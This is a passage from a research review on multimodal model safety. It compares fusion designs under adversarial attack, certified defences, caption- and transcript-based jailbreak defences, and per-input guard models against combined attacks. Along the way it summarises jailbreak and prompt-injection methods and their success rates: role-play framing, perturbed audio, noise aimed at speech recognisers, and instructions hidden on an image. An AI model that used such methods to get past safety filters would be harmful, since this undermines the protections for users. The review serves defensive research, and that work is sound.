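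Three models are too few to rule out a relationship, but there is good reason to expect preference and jailbreak success to differ. A conflict test measures which of several competing claims a model accepts. A jailbreak may contain no competing claims, and its success depends on whether the model refuses. A model can therefore discount a recording as evidence and still comply with a request in it. In *The Alignment Curse*, spoken persuasion attacks on Qwen3-Omni were nearly as harmful as written ones, even though omni-models give audio little weight in conflicts.

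The link to social bias is also an inference, because none of these conflict studies measured whether an attack makes a model's output more stereotyped or discriminatory. An attack plausibly could, since *Edu-MMBias* found that pictures of students influenced GPT-4o's decisions more than written descriptions did. If a model gives images too much weight, a person's appearance might override their written qualifications, and an attacker could exploit that by altering the picture.

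Testing this would require measuring the same decisions for different groups with and without an attack. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants from each of two groups. If an attack raises both rates to 30%, it makes the model less accurate but adds no gap between the groups. If it raises one rate to 20% and the other to 40%, it also creates a 20-point gap.

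## Are models that merge modalities late harder to fool?

Late fusion merges only the finished outputs of separate networks, so an altered recording can't change the features that the video network extracts. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to expect late fusion to be robust, and adds that the system can ignore a missing modality. However, the altered recording still changes the audio network's output, which counts towards the final answer. Whether late fusion helps depends on how the system combines the outputs and on how well the unaltered inputs support the right answer on their own.

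### When averaging survives an attack

Suppose a model averages the outputs of three networks that choose between two answers, and they give the right one probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. If an attacker drives the first to 0, the average falls from 0.83 to 0.53, and the right answer still wins. With only the first two networks, the same attack leaves an average of 0.4, and the right answer loses. A third network isn't always enough. If the two unaltered networks had each given 0.7, the average would be 0.47, and the right answer would still lose.

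The attack has a limited effect in this example because a probability can't fall below 0. Many systems instead average logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and these have no lower limit. In a two-way choice, a network that gives the right answer a probability of $p$ gives it a lead of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ in logits. The two unaltered networks each give it a probability of 0.8, for a combined lead of 2.77, so the attack succeeds if it pushes the first network's lead below −2.77, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06. A system that averages logits therefore gets the answer wrong if the first network's probability falls to 0.05, while one that averages probabilities still gets it right at 0.

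Multiplying the probabilities has the same weakness. *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is equivalent to adding the logits, apart from a correction for how common each answer is.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2022

The main experiments comparing fusion designs predate current multimodal language models. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) report the clearest result in favour of late fusion in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition Through the Lens of Adversary*. They trained networks to recognise 527 types of sound event, such as sirens and speech, in ten-second YouTube clips. One network merged video features with the spectrogram at the start (early fusion), two merged the features partway through (middle fusion), and one combined the predictions of complete audio and video networks (late fusion).

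The researchers then computed a single perturbation for each network and added it to the audio of every clip, leaving the video unchanged. The table shows mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks clips containing an event above clips without it (a perfect score is 1).

| Fusion | No attack | Audio attacked | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 0.41 | 0.07 | 83% |
| Middle, first version | 0.41 | 0.19 | 54% |
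| Middle, second version | 0.44 | 0.21 | 52% |
| Late | 0.44 | 0.27 | 39% |

Under an attack of the same size, an audio-only network fell from 0.39 to 0.10. Video therefore helped the late-fusion network withstand the attack but did not protect the early-fusion network. The late-fusion network was also the largest of the four, so its size may have contributed. Without a score for video alone, it is unclear whether late fusion combined the two inputs well under attack or merely kept some of the accuracy of a video network that was not attacked.

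Late fusion was no harder to fool than middle fusion on one task in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022). The task was to name the action in a kitchen video from the frames, the motion between frames and the sound. Late fusion averaged the logits of three networks, while middle fusion joined the networks' features before the final layers. Attacking any one input cut accuracy to 0.0% with both methods, from 27.6% with late fusion and 30.2% with middle fusion.

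The two unaltered inputs still contained enough information to do much better, since networks trained on only those two got 21.9% to 25.6% of the actions right. Late fusion kept the features of those inputs intact, but averaging let one extreme score override them, as in the logit example.

Keeping the fusion method secret didn't protect late or middle fusion. When Yang and colleagues computed the perturbation against a network that used only one input, without using the other inputs or the fusion method, accuracy still fell to 0.5% or less with both designs. Late fusion did slightly better against a weaker attack that steered the system towards the label of a randomly chosen clip, keeping 4.0% to 5.3% accuracy compared with 2.0% to 2.6% for middle fusion. But it did slightly worse at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. Replacing one word per sentence cut its accuracy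 from 78.1% to 35.5% and middle fusion's from 79.8% to 39.5%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared early and late fusion in systems that detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists using a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The early-fusion network took the colours and the LiDAR data as five channels of one image. It was much more robust than the late-fusion network when the attack covered the whole camera image. The two were nearly equally robust when the attack changed only the pixels around cars, or when it changed the LiDAR data.

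The difference largely disappeared after adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked examples. But training on attacks against one sensor reduced robustness to attacks on the other, and often to attacks on the same sensor. Protecting one modality at a time can therefore make a model easier to fool when the modalities share later layers. Training on attacks against the whole camera image also cut the early-fusion network's mean average precision on normal data from 0.361 to 0.200.

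### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "late". In the camera-and-LiDAR study, "late" fusion meant that separate feature extractors fed a shared output stage. Gao and colleagues would call this middle fusion, since the networks exchange information before producing an answer. By that definition, the study compared early with middle fusion, and it provides little evidence about merging finished outputs. Yang and colleagues compared middle with late fusion. Only the audio-visual experiment tested both early and late fusion.

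The attacks also differed in strength. Li and colleagues used one perturbation for all clips, while the other two groups computed a new one for each input. A perturbation tailored to a clip can exploit that clip's weaknesses, which may be why late fusion kept more than half its precision in the first experiment but lost all its accuracy in the second.

Whether the inputs line up may matter too. Wang and colleagues aligned the LiDAR data with the camera image pixel by pixel, so an early-fusion network could compare colour and distance at the same point from its first layer. A spectrogram and a set of video features don't line up in this way. This could explain why early fusion worked better for driving than for sound events, although none of the experiments tested it.

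### Comparing the inputs to find the altered one

Yang and colleagues also designed a fusion layer that tries to identify and exclude the attacked input. Given features $z$ from $k$ modalities, a small "odd-one-out" network estimates $k+1$ probabilities: one for each modality being altered, and one for none of them being altered. The layer also computes $k+1$ combinations of the features. Each of the first $k$ leaves out one modality, and the last uses them all. The output is

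$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

where $o_i$ is the estimated probability and $e_i$ the matching combination. If the network is 90% sure that the audio is altered, the combination without audio gets 90% of the weight.

The researchers trained this layer on attacked examples and then tested it with adaptive attacks computed against the whole defended system. Accuracy on kitchen actions was 16.8% when the frames were attacked and 22.1% when either the motion or the sound was attacked, instead of 0.0%. On a driving task with a camera image and two depth maps, average precision for cars under attack was 85% to 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for ordinary middle fusion. The defence had little effect on accuracy when nothing was attacked.

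The method worked best when the inputs were redundant. On the driving task, where all three inputs describe the positions of the same objects, the odd-one-out network identified the altered input 93.5% to 98.2% of the time. On the kitchen videos, it did so 73.4% to 88.6% of the time and recognised unaltered inputs as unaltered only 66.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute these weaker results to the kitchen inputs having less information in common. The method also assumes that only one modality is attacked and that there are at least three, because a disagreement between two inputs shows that something is wrong but not which input to distrust.

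This defence depends on comparing modalities, which limits how separate they can be. When the odd-one-out network received only each modality's logits, its success at identifying the altered kitchen input fell to between 41.3% and 54.7%. A strict late-fusion system, which passes on only final scores, would discard much of the information that reveals an attack.

### A robustness bound for late fusion

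Gong and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much an attacker must change the inputs to a late-fusion classifier. Let $R(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes a wrong answer tie with the right one. For each modality $m$, the bound uses three quantities:

- $\xi_m$ is the confidence margin, the right answer's logit minus the logit of its closest competitor.
- $\tau_m$ is the sensitivity, the most that this margin can change per unit of change in the input. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant.
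- $w_m$ is the weight of the modality in the average.

With two modalities, the bound is

$$R(x) \ge \frac{w_1\xi_1 + w_2\xi_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2\tau_1^2 + w_2^2\tau_2^2}}$$

By this bound, a late-fusion system is harder to fool when its networks are confident in the right answer and their outputs change slowly as their inputs change. To force a tie, the attacker must remove the whole weighted margin in the numerator. Changing the two inputs by $d_1$ and $d_2$ removes at most $w_1\tau_1 d_1 + w_2\tau_2 d_2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that is no more than the denominator multiplied by the total change, $\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}$, so the total change must be at least the numerator divided by the denominator.

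For example, suppose the weights are equal, the margins are 4 and 2, and both sensitivities are 1. The attacker must then make a change of at least 4.24. If the first network's sensitivity is 10 instead, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.60, so one fragile network can remove most of the protection even when the other is just as stable as before.

The same proof shows what an unaltered second input contributes. If the attacker can change only the first input, the required change is at least

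$$\frac{w_1\xi_1 + w_2\xi_2}{w_1\tau_1} = \frac{\xi_1}{\tau_1} + \frac{w_2\xi_2}{w_1\tau_1}$$

The first term is the guarantee for the first network alone, and the second is the benefit of adding another input. With the fragile network above, the guarantee rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the second network favoured the wrong answer by 2, its contribution would be negative and the guarantee would fall to 0.2.

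The bound gives no figure for early fusion, so it doesn't show that late fusion is more robust. A deep network's sensitivity is also hard to establish, and overestimating it makes the guarantee very small. With more than two possible answers, the calculation must cover every wrong answer, because the wrong answer that scores highest before an attack may not be the one that overtakes the right answer.

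Gong and colleagues used the bound to motivate a training method that uses the more reliable modality to train the weaker one to rule out wrong answers. They tested it with random noise, not adversarial attacks. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the method raised the accuracy of late fusion on posts that combine images and text from 55.2% to 63.0%. Three methods that merge features inside the network scored 53.9%, 57.8% and 59.1%. Without this training, late fusion was therefore no more robust to noise than merging features.

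Gao and colleagues limit how far the final probabilities of a late-fusion system can move. Their method adjusts the logits of the altered modality to make the final answer less sensitive to them. If the input changes by $\epsilon$, the probabilities change by at most

$$l\sqrt{\frac{\gamma K}{2(1-\gamma)}}\;\lVert\epsilon\rVert$$

where $K$ is the number of possible answers, $l$ is the sensitivity of the network's features and $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. A lower $\gamma$ gives a stronger guarantee but allows a larger adjustment to the logits. In a test that combined pictures of digits with recordings of them, the method raised accuracy under audio noise from 80.4% to 84.5%. The researchers applied it only to the audio, which they knew to be noisy. In practice, a system would first have to work out which input to distrust.

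### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no attack within a stated limit, adaptive or not, can change the output. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) obtains this guarantee by sampling each modality independently. It randomly keeps a few elements of each input, such as video frames or pieces of audio, and runs the model on only those. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer.

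If the attacker changes only a few elements, most samples will contain none of them. Suppose modality $i$ has $n_i$ elements, the system keeps $k_i$, and the attacker modifies at most $r_i$. The probability that a sample contains no modified element is

$$q = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i} \bigg/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

The attack can affect at most a share $1-q$ of the samples. In the worst case, all of these switch from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by $2(1-q)$. Ignoring a tiny rounding correction, the answer is therefore safe if

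$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-q)$$

where $p_A$ is a lower estimate of the leading answer's share of all possible samples and $p_B$ is an upper estimate of the runner-up's share.

Wang and colleagues tested this on recognising emotions in videos of actors. The system kept 5 of each video's 108 image frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio elements. If the attacker modifies eight of each, $q$ is about 0.61, so the leading answer must be ahead by about 78 percentage points. The system guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the videos. An earlier method, which sampled images and audio from one combined pool, guaranteed none. Sampling them independently helps because the system can keep a larger share of the images than of the audio.

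With ten modifications in each modality, the share of videos covered by the guarantee fell to 0%. The guarantee then requires a lead of about 93 points, which even a unanimous vote over the experiment's 100 samples can't establish at the researchers' confidence level. The proof no longer works at that point, but an attack could still fail.

The certificate covers only attacks that change a few elements, by any amount. Eight audio elements are about 0.01% of the recording. The certificate doesn't cover a faint perturbation spread over the whole recording, like the one in the audio-visual experiment. The emotion classifier merged image and audio features internally, so the protection comes from sampling the inputs separately and doesn't require late fusion.

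More recent work extends certificates to models that generate text. It builds on randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and uses the consistency of the results to prove a limit on what an attack can do. For a classifier, the method can count votes for each label, but a language model may word its answer differently each time. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* with a classifier that compares the answers. Their guarantee holds only if that classifier's error rate stays within a known limit.

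In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a safety filter against simultaneous changes to text and images. They argue that separate certificates for each modality are not enough when a decision depends on how the inputs relate. Their certificate covers only the filter's decision, not a language model's output. Jain and colleagues write in their March 2026 survey that certifying the whole process, from fusion to text generation and instruction following, is still challenging.

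### Do these results apply to language models?

The case for late fusion is strongest when each input alone is enough to answer the question. Either a face or a voice can reveal an emotion, and either a camera or LiDAR can detect a car. The medicine-bottle request, however, needs both the photo and the recording.

Averaging separate scores can't handle even a simple version of this problem. Imagine two photos, one of ibuprofen and one of paracetamol, and two questions, "Is this ibuprofen?" and "Is this paracetamol?" The answer should be yes when the photo and question match, and no otherwise. Let $a_I$ and $a_P$ be the image network's scores for "yes" on the two photos, and $b_I$ and $b_P$ the text network's scores on the two questions. The total for the two matching pairs is

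$$(a_I + b_I) + (a_P + b_P)$$

and the total for the two mismatched pairs is

$$(a_I + b_P) + (a_P + b_I)$$

The two matching pairs always have the same total score as the two mismatched pairs, so the system can't score both matching pairs above a threshold and both mismatched pairs below it. It therefore gets at least one of the four wrong even without an attack. Compositional harm poses the same difficulty because it also depends on the combination of inputs.

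Attackers may also control more than the experiments on single-source attacks assume. In those experiments the attacker alters only one input, but in a jailbreak the user normally supplies all of them. Prompt injection fits the assumption better, since an outsider may control only the photo. Even then, a defence based on finding the input inconsistent with the others could work poorly, because an ordinary question and photo often have little information in common.

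Gong and colleagues tried late fusion with language models, but they merged the outputs of two small vision-language models rather than of separate modalities. They averaged the models' answer scores on multiple-choice questions about photos. The combination was right 84.87% of the time, compared with 83.71% and 84.76% for the models alone. Both models received the photo and the question, so an altered photo would have reached both. The researchers didn't test an attack.

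A fair test of separate pathways in a language model would attack each input in turn and also measure accuracy on questions that require both inputs. Otherwise, a system could appear robust to altered images because it makes little use of them. The system can't answer questions that require both inputs unless the image network passes on more than a score. If the network passes on a written description, the system becomes a cascade.

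## Does converting images and speech to text first make a model safer or fairer?

A cascade gives its language model words instead of a score, so the model can still connect the photo of the medicine bottle with the spoken question. Converting images and recordings to text might also make the system safer and fairer, depending on what the converter writes down. The model may refuse harmful requests most reliably when they are written, and it can't react directly to a face or an accent if it receives only text.

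### Answering from a caption

In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on five open image models that are now several generations old. They began with VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need to answer the request. With the picture attached, four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without it, all five did so nearly 100% of the time. The models had evidently kept the refusals they learned from text, but the picture stopped those refusals from working.

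The models were also good at recognising their own unsafe answers. When LLaVA-1.5-7B judged 1,000 of its answers, half of them unsafe, it was right more than 95% of the time. The defence uses both findings:

1. The model answers the question with the image, as usual.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user receives the answer and the process stops.
3. If it does find harm, it writes a caption for the image with the user's question in mind.
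4. It answers again from the question and the caption, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The table shows the percentage of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, where most of the harmful content is in the image.

| Type of image | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Generated picture | 85.0 | 95.4 |
| Harmful words shown as an image | 48.1 | 90.3 |
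| Generated picture with the words underneath | 48.8 | 86.4 |

The 48.1 and 48.8 are averages calculated from the paper's results for each category of harm. The paper gives lower averages, 31.7 and 32.1, but these don't match its category results or the gains it reports.

Conversion to text can't explain the whole improvement. When Gou and colleagues gave the model the same harmful requests entirely as text, 81.9% of its answers were harmless, lower than any result with the defence. They attribute the difference to the instruction in the fourth step.

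They also tested showing the model the image again in that step, alongside the caption. On VLSafe, the share of harmless answers fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. The undefended model's share was about 20%, so most of the improvement remained. The fall was larger on MM-SafetyBench. Removing the image therefore seems to matter most when the image itself contains the harmful request.

The defence barely changed performance on ordinary tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score went from 64.6 to 64.2 on MMBench and from 30.5 to 30.6 on MM-Vet, two general tests of image understanding. But this is weak evidence that captions can replace images, because the models wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of their answers to these harmless questions and kept the image for all the others.

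The results for another model, ShareGPT4V-7B, allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy falls when a caption replaces the image. The model flagged 4.24% of its MMBench answers, and its overall score fell by 0.4 points. If the whole fall came from the flagged questions, accuracy on them dropped by about 9 points. When the model wrote a generic caption without considering the question, the overall score fell by 0.7 points, or about 17 points on the flagged questions under the same assumption. In one example, the caption written for the question gave the positions of two elephants, which the user had asked about. The generic caption left them out.

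### Using a stronger model to describe the image

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) extracts more from the image and checks it together with the user's text. It first compares the request with known harmful and harmless examples, and continues only if the result crosses a threshold. It then makes two altered versions of the image. One separates the regions that get most of a vision model's attention from those that tend to get little, where an attacker might hide something, and the other removes the background. A third tool reads any words in the image.

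GPT-4o describes the altered versions in writing. The system combines these descriptions, the extracted words and the user's question in one prompt, which instructs the target model to look for a threat before answering. Since the model receives everything together, it could in principle detect when the picture makes a harmless question dangerous.

Wang and colleagues tested DefenSee on MM-SafetyBench with two older models, MiniGPT-4 and a version of LLaVA. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three types of image, and the percentage of 218 harmless requests that each defence rejected. AdaShield-S puts a fixed written warning before the user's question and converts nothing to text.

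| Defence | MiniGPT-4: attacks | MiniGPT-4: false rejections | LLaVA: attacks | LLaVA: false rejections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 47.3 | not given | 40.7 | not given |
| *Eyes Closed, Safety On* | 43.0 | 3.9 | 35.1 | 3.2 |
| AdaShield-S | 10.3 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 30.3 |
| DefenSee | 1.4 | 12.2 | 0.1 | 13.8 |

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* did far worse here than in its developers' own tests. One reason is that Gou and colleagues had left out five of the benchmark's 13 categories, including legal and financial advice, because even text-only models handled them badly. On MiniGPT-4, the defence made almost no difference in those five. But it also did little in some of the eight categories they had tested. When the image showed harmful words, for example, the attack success rate for fraud fell only from 50.65% to 40.26%.

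The scoring probably contributed too. The success rates average two measures, one based on GPT-4o's judgement and one that counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. A harmless answer without such a phrase counts as half a success. This puts *Eyes Closed, Safety On* at a disadvantage because it is designed to produce a harmless answer, whereas DefenSee's prompt gives the model a fixed refusal sentence to use.

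It is also unclear how much of DefenSee's protection comes from describing the image. On LLaVA, the written warning alone cut the attack success rate from 40.7% to 0.5%, which left almost nothing for the descriptions to improve. The descriptions may have helped more on MiniGPT-4, where 1.4% of attacks succeeded against DefenSee, compared with 10.3% against the warning alone. DefenSee also rejected fewer harmless requests than the warning did, but this could be because its first step switches the defence off for requests that look harmless.

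Removing any one of the three image tools made little difference. On pictures with words underneath, the attack success rate rose from 1.79% to between 1.90% and 2.26%. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker model's own captions would protect it equally well.

### Refusing speech with and without a transcript

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) provides the most controlled comparison for speech. It tested a cascade and LLaMA-Omni, a joint model, on the 520 AdvBench requests read aloud. Both systems used the same speech encoder, Whisper-large-v3, and language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The cascade refused 98.08% of the spoken requests, while LLaMA-Omni refused only 11.35%, although it refused 98.46% of the same requests in writing. LLaMA-Omni's extra training had therefore preserved its refusals for text, but they rarely extended to speech.

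LLaMA-Omni may have failed to refuse some requests because it didn't understand them. It answered 25.93% of spoken multiple-choice questions with four options correctly, about the same as guessing. The researchers also identified refusals by looking for set phrases, so a confused answer counted as unsafe.

Other joint models in the same test refused spoken requests just as reliably as a cascade. GPT-4o's audio version refused 98.65% of the requests, compared with 98.27% for a cascade that passed Whisper's transcripts to GPT-4o. Qwen2-Audio refused 96.73% whether the requests were given as speech or text. A joint model can therefore learn to refuse spoken requests, at least when the request is plain and the recording is clean.

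Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceAgentBench*, ran a harder test on newer systems. They used 256 recordings in English and 480 in six Indian languages to ask voice assistants to carry out harmful tasks with software tools. They told every system to refuse harmful requests, and half of the requests contained hints that made refusal harder. The table shows the percentage of requests each system refused.

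| System | Type | English | Indian languages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Whisper + Gemma 3 27B | Cascade | 59.56 | 38.20 |
| Whisper + Qwen3 8B | Cascade | 55.97 | 46.47 |
| Whisper + Llama 3.3 70B | Cascade | 38.97 | 47.08 |
| KimiAudio 7B | Joint | 51.78 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Joint | 19.72 | 4.70 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 7B | Joint | 7.45 | 15.28 |

The cascades refused more often on average, but they also had different and mostly larger language models. The Qwen3 cascade and KimiAudio are the closest match in size, and the gap between them in English was only 4 points. KimiAudio refused more English requests than the cascade with Llama 3.3 70B.

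The difference was much larger in the Indian languages, where every cascade refused at least 38% of requests and no joint model refused more than about 15%. But a low refusal rate doesn't mean a model could have completed the task. On ordinary tasks in these languages, Qwen2.5-Omni filled in the tool settings correctly less than 1% of the time.

The cascades' advantage also depended on the instruction to refuse. On a sample of English and Hindi requests, removing that instruction cut the refusal rates of the Gemma and Llama cascades to about a quarter of their previous level, while the rates for KimiAudio and the Qwen3 cascade fell less. The apparent benefit of a transcript may therefore come partly from text models being better at following written safety instructions.

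### Which audio attacks survive transcription?

How much a transcript could protect a model depends on how many audio attacks work through sound rather than wording. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on ten open audio models, using 100 harmful requests. The study didn't test a cascade, so the last column below is a prediction based on how each attack works.

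| Attack | Success rate | Would it survive transcription? |
|---|---:|---|
| None (plain spoken request) | 7.1% | Yes |
| Jailbreak wording read aloud | 17.6% | Yes |
| Request placed in a story or role-play | 37.6% | Yes |
| Request surrounded by harmless material | 16.5% | Yes |
| Many versions with different voices and languages | 45.8% | Partly |
| Many versions with altered sound | 22.3% | Mostly not |

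An accurate transcript removes changes to accent, emotion and apparent age, but keeps a change of language. The scoring also favored the last two attacks, because it counted them as successful if any one version worked. For example, a 3% chance on each of 20 independent tries would give a 46% success rate. The story attack, which a cascade would pass on intact, may therefore be the most effective of the six per attempt.

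Accurate transcription doesn't protect a model from wording that already works as a text attack, which is why Chen and colleagues treat a cascade as the extreme case of the alignment curse. But speaking and transcribing an attack can weaken it if it depends on exact characters. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) found that text attacks produced by automated optimisation worked much better when typed than when spoken and transcribed.

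Transcription should help most against attacks hidden in the sound. In *SPIRIT* (2025), adding specially computed noise to harmful spoken requests made attacks on Qwen2-Audio succeed 79.47% of the time. Without the noise, the model complied with none of the requests, spoken or written. Random noise didn't have this effect. If a speech recogniser transcribed the attacked recordings correctly, the language model would receive the same written requests that Qwen2-Audio refused.

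However, an attacker who knows about the cascade can instead compute noise that fools the speech recogniser, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2018. Feng and colleagues describe more recent sound triggers that work against Whisper. Such an attack can change the words the language model reads, but the model's text safeguards still apply to them. Those safeguards would probably stop a plainly harmful request, but they might miss an instruction that looks harmless, such as one to send a file to a certain address.

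### When a joint model already behaves like a cascade

Some joint models may already work much like a cascade. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) paired Whisper with the language models inside three joint speech models and compared the answers with those of the joint models. The tasks were ordinary ones, such as sorting news by topic, and didn't include harmful requests.

The theory behind it asks how much a recording reveals beyond its words. Let $A$ be the recording, $T$ the transcript and $Y$ the correct answer. Billa defines the acoustic surplus as

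$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the topic of a news story is clear from the words, the surplus is close to zero and the two designs should give the same answers. If the question is whether a speaker is being sarcastic, the tone may add a lot, and a cascade will miss it.

Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

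$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of answers that match and $p_e$ is the share expected to match by chance. Ultravox, one of the joint models, had a kappa of 0.93 with its matching cascade on news topics. With four equally common topics, that means the two agreed about 95% of the time. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic in 96% of cases. The transcript was correct in most of these cases, so the mistakes came mainly from the shared language model. Qwen2-Audio behaved less like its cascade, with a kappa of 0.54 on judging whether a review was positive.

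Adding a separate transcriber to a model like Ultravox might change little when a request's wording is plainly harmful. But a model that agrees with a cascade on news topics won't necessarily agree with it on refusals, and LLaMA-Omni, a joint model, refuses far less often than a cascade built from the same parts.

These models also benefited less than expected from the tone of voice that a cascade discards. In recognising emotions, a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B was 51.8% accurate, compared with 30.2% to 43.6% for the three open joint models and 51.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini did make better use of the sound in detecting sarcasm, scoring 68.1% against the cascade's 60.0%. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) similarly found that cascades sometimes matched or beat joint models on tasks that seem to depend on sound. These results mostly reflect how poorly the joint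 models used the recording, so discarding the sound will put cascades at a greater disadvantage as joint models improve.

The cascade handled background noise better. When other voices were as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy on positive and negative reviews fell by 10.2 points, while the cascade's fell by 2.6. Billa attributes the smaller drop to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied recordings.

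### Errors, delays and attacks on the converter

A converter can also make mistakes in the conversations that matter most for safety. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured Whisper's errors on synthetic unsafe conversations and found noticeably more in those about self-harm. The smaller Whisper-Base made up to nearly three times as many errors as Whisper-Large. A cascade could therefore lose both the distress in a person's voice and the words that express it.

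Conversion also takes time. On Wang and colleagues' hardware, a model took about 5.2 seconds per request undefended, 6.7 with DefenSee and more than 15 with *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. The last figure is an average over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Most requests in normal use are harmless, so the model would usually stop after checking its first answer and the wait would be shorter. For speech, Jain and colleagues note that joint models start answering sooner than cascades.

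The captioner is usually a joint model too, so an altered image can affect its caption. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* has another weakness because it removes the image only if the model first classifies its own answer as harmful, normally with the image still in its input. An adaptive attacker could try to design an image that produces a harmful answer and also makes the model classify that answer as safe. Gou and colleagues didn't test such an attack, and Wang and colleagues leave adversarial perturbations to future work.

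Even an accurate caption can pass on an attack. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, the caption repeats a harmful phrase from the image, which lets the language model recognise and refuse it. But if an outsider had written an instruction on the medicine label, an equally accurate caption would pass that instruction to the model as text.

### Does removing the face or voice remove the bias?

Converting images and speech to text may reduce social bias. GPT-4o in *Edu-MMBias* and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Holtermann and colleagues' tests showed less bias when they received text instead of a picture or a voice. But the researchers wrote that text for the tests, whereas a real cascade would rely on whatever its captioner or speech recogniser produced.

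A captioner may mention gender or race when nobody asked. One caption in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* describes the person in the picture as a man, although the user's question was about skis. The captioner can also guess wrongly, such as by assuming that a guard is male, and a language model that receives only the caption can't correct the mistake. Asking the captioner to leave out personal characteristics could help, but it would also remove relevant ones, such as a patient's age when the user asks about a dose of medicine.

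Transcribing speech first may move the bias from the language model to the speech recogniser. Suppose a joint model gives useful answers to 90% of questions from speakers with one accent and 80% from speakers with another. A cascade removes the accent before the question reaches the language model, which then gives useful answers to 90% of correctly transcribed questions from either group. If the recogniser correctly transcribes 95% of the first group's questions but only 85% of the second's, and a bad transcript never leads to a useful answer, the final rates are 85.5% and 76.5%. The gap shrinks only from 10 points to 9, and both groups get fewer useful answers than before.

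Jain and colleagues found that transcription can affect languages unevenly. Replacing Whisper's output with correct transcripts improved the cascades' average accuracy in filling in tool settings by at least 24% in the Indian languages other than Hindi. A speech recogniser built for Indian languages recovered roughly 40% to 55% of the accuracy lost to transcription errors in most of these languages, so the choice of recogniser can greatly affect fairness.

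None of these experiments measured the net effect of text conversion on social bias. That would require giving the same faces and voices to a joint model and to a cascade with the same language model, then comparing the gaps between groups in the final answers. The two image defences would probably change little in such a test, because they are designed to act only when a request or an answer looks harmful. Neither would normally act if a model were choosing which of two students to recommend, so the model would still see both faces.

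## Can a separate safety check on each input catch a combined attack?

Unlike a cascade, a separate guard model for each input doesn't change what the joint model receives. However accurate these guards are, they can't reliably catch harm that arises only when the inputs are combined.

### A fire, a blizzard and two requests

Suppose a system always receives one of two photos with one of two written requests. One photo shows a kitchen on fire, and the other shows a blizzard outside a front door. One request asks the model to persuade the user to stay indoors, and the other asks it to persuade the user to go outside. All four pairs are equally likely. Two are dangerous because they ask the model to keep the user in a burning house or send them into a blizzard.

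| Photo | "Persuade me to stay indoors" | "Persuade me to go outside" |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen on fire | Harmful | Harmless |
| Blizzard | Harmless | Harmful |

A safety check on the photo alone is right half the time, whichever label it gives, because each photo appears in one harmful pair and one harmless pair. The same is true of a check on the request alone. More training wouldn't help either check, because neither input on its own determines whether the pair is harmful. A check on both inputs together can classify every pair correctly.

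Let $Y$ be whether the pair is harmful, $V$ the photo and $T$ the request. In terms of mutual information,

$$I(Y;V) = 0, \qquad I(Y;T) = 0, \qquad I(Y;V,T) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Information that only the combination provides is called synergistic. The term comes from partial information decomposition, a method that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010 and that inspired a defence by Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*. The method splits what two sources reveal together into four parts:

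$$I(Y;V,T) = R + U_V + U_T + S$$

$R$ is the redundant information, which either source provides alone. $U_V$ is unique to the photo, $U_T$ is unique to the request, and $S$ is the synergistic part. The photo alone provides $R + U_V$ and the request alone provides $R + U_T$. Both sums are zero here, and none of the parts can be negative, so the whole bit is synergistic.

Two separate guards can do somewhat better than one if the system blocks a pair whenever either guard rejects its input. For example, one guard could always reject the fire photo and the other the request to go outside. This would block both harmful pairs, but also one of the two harmless ones.

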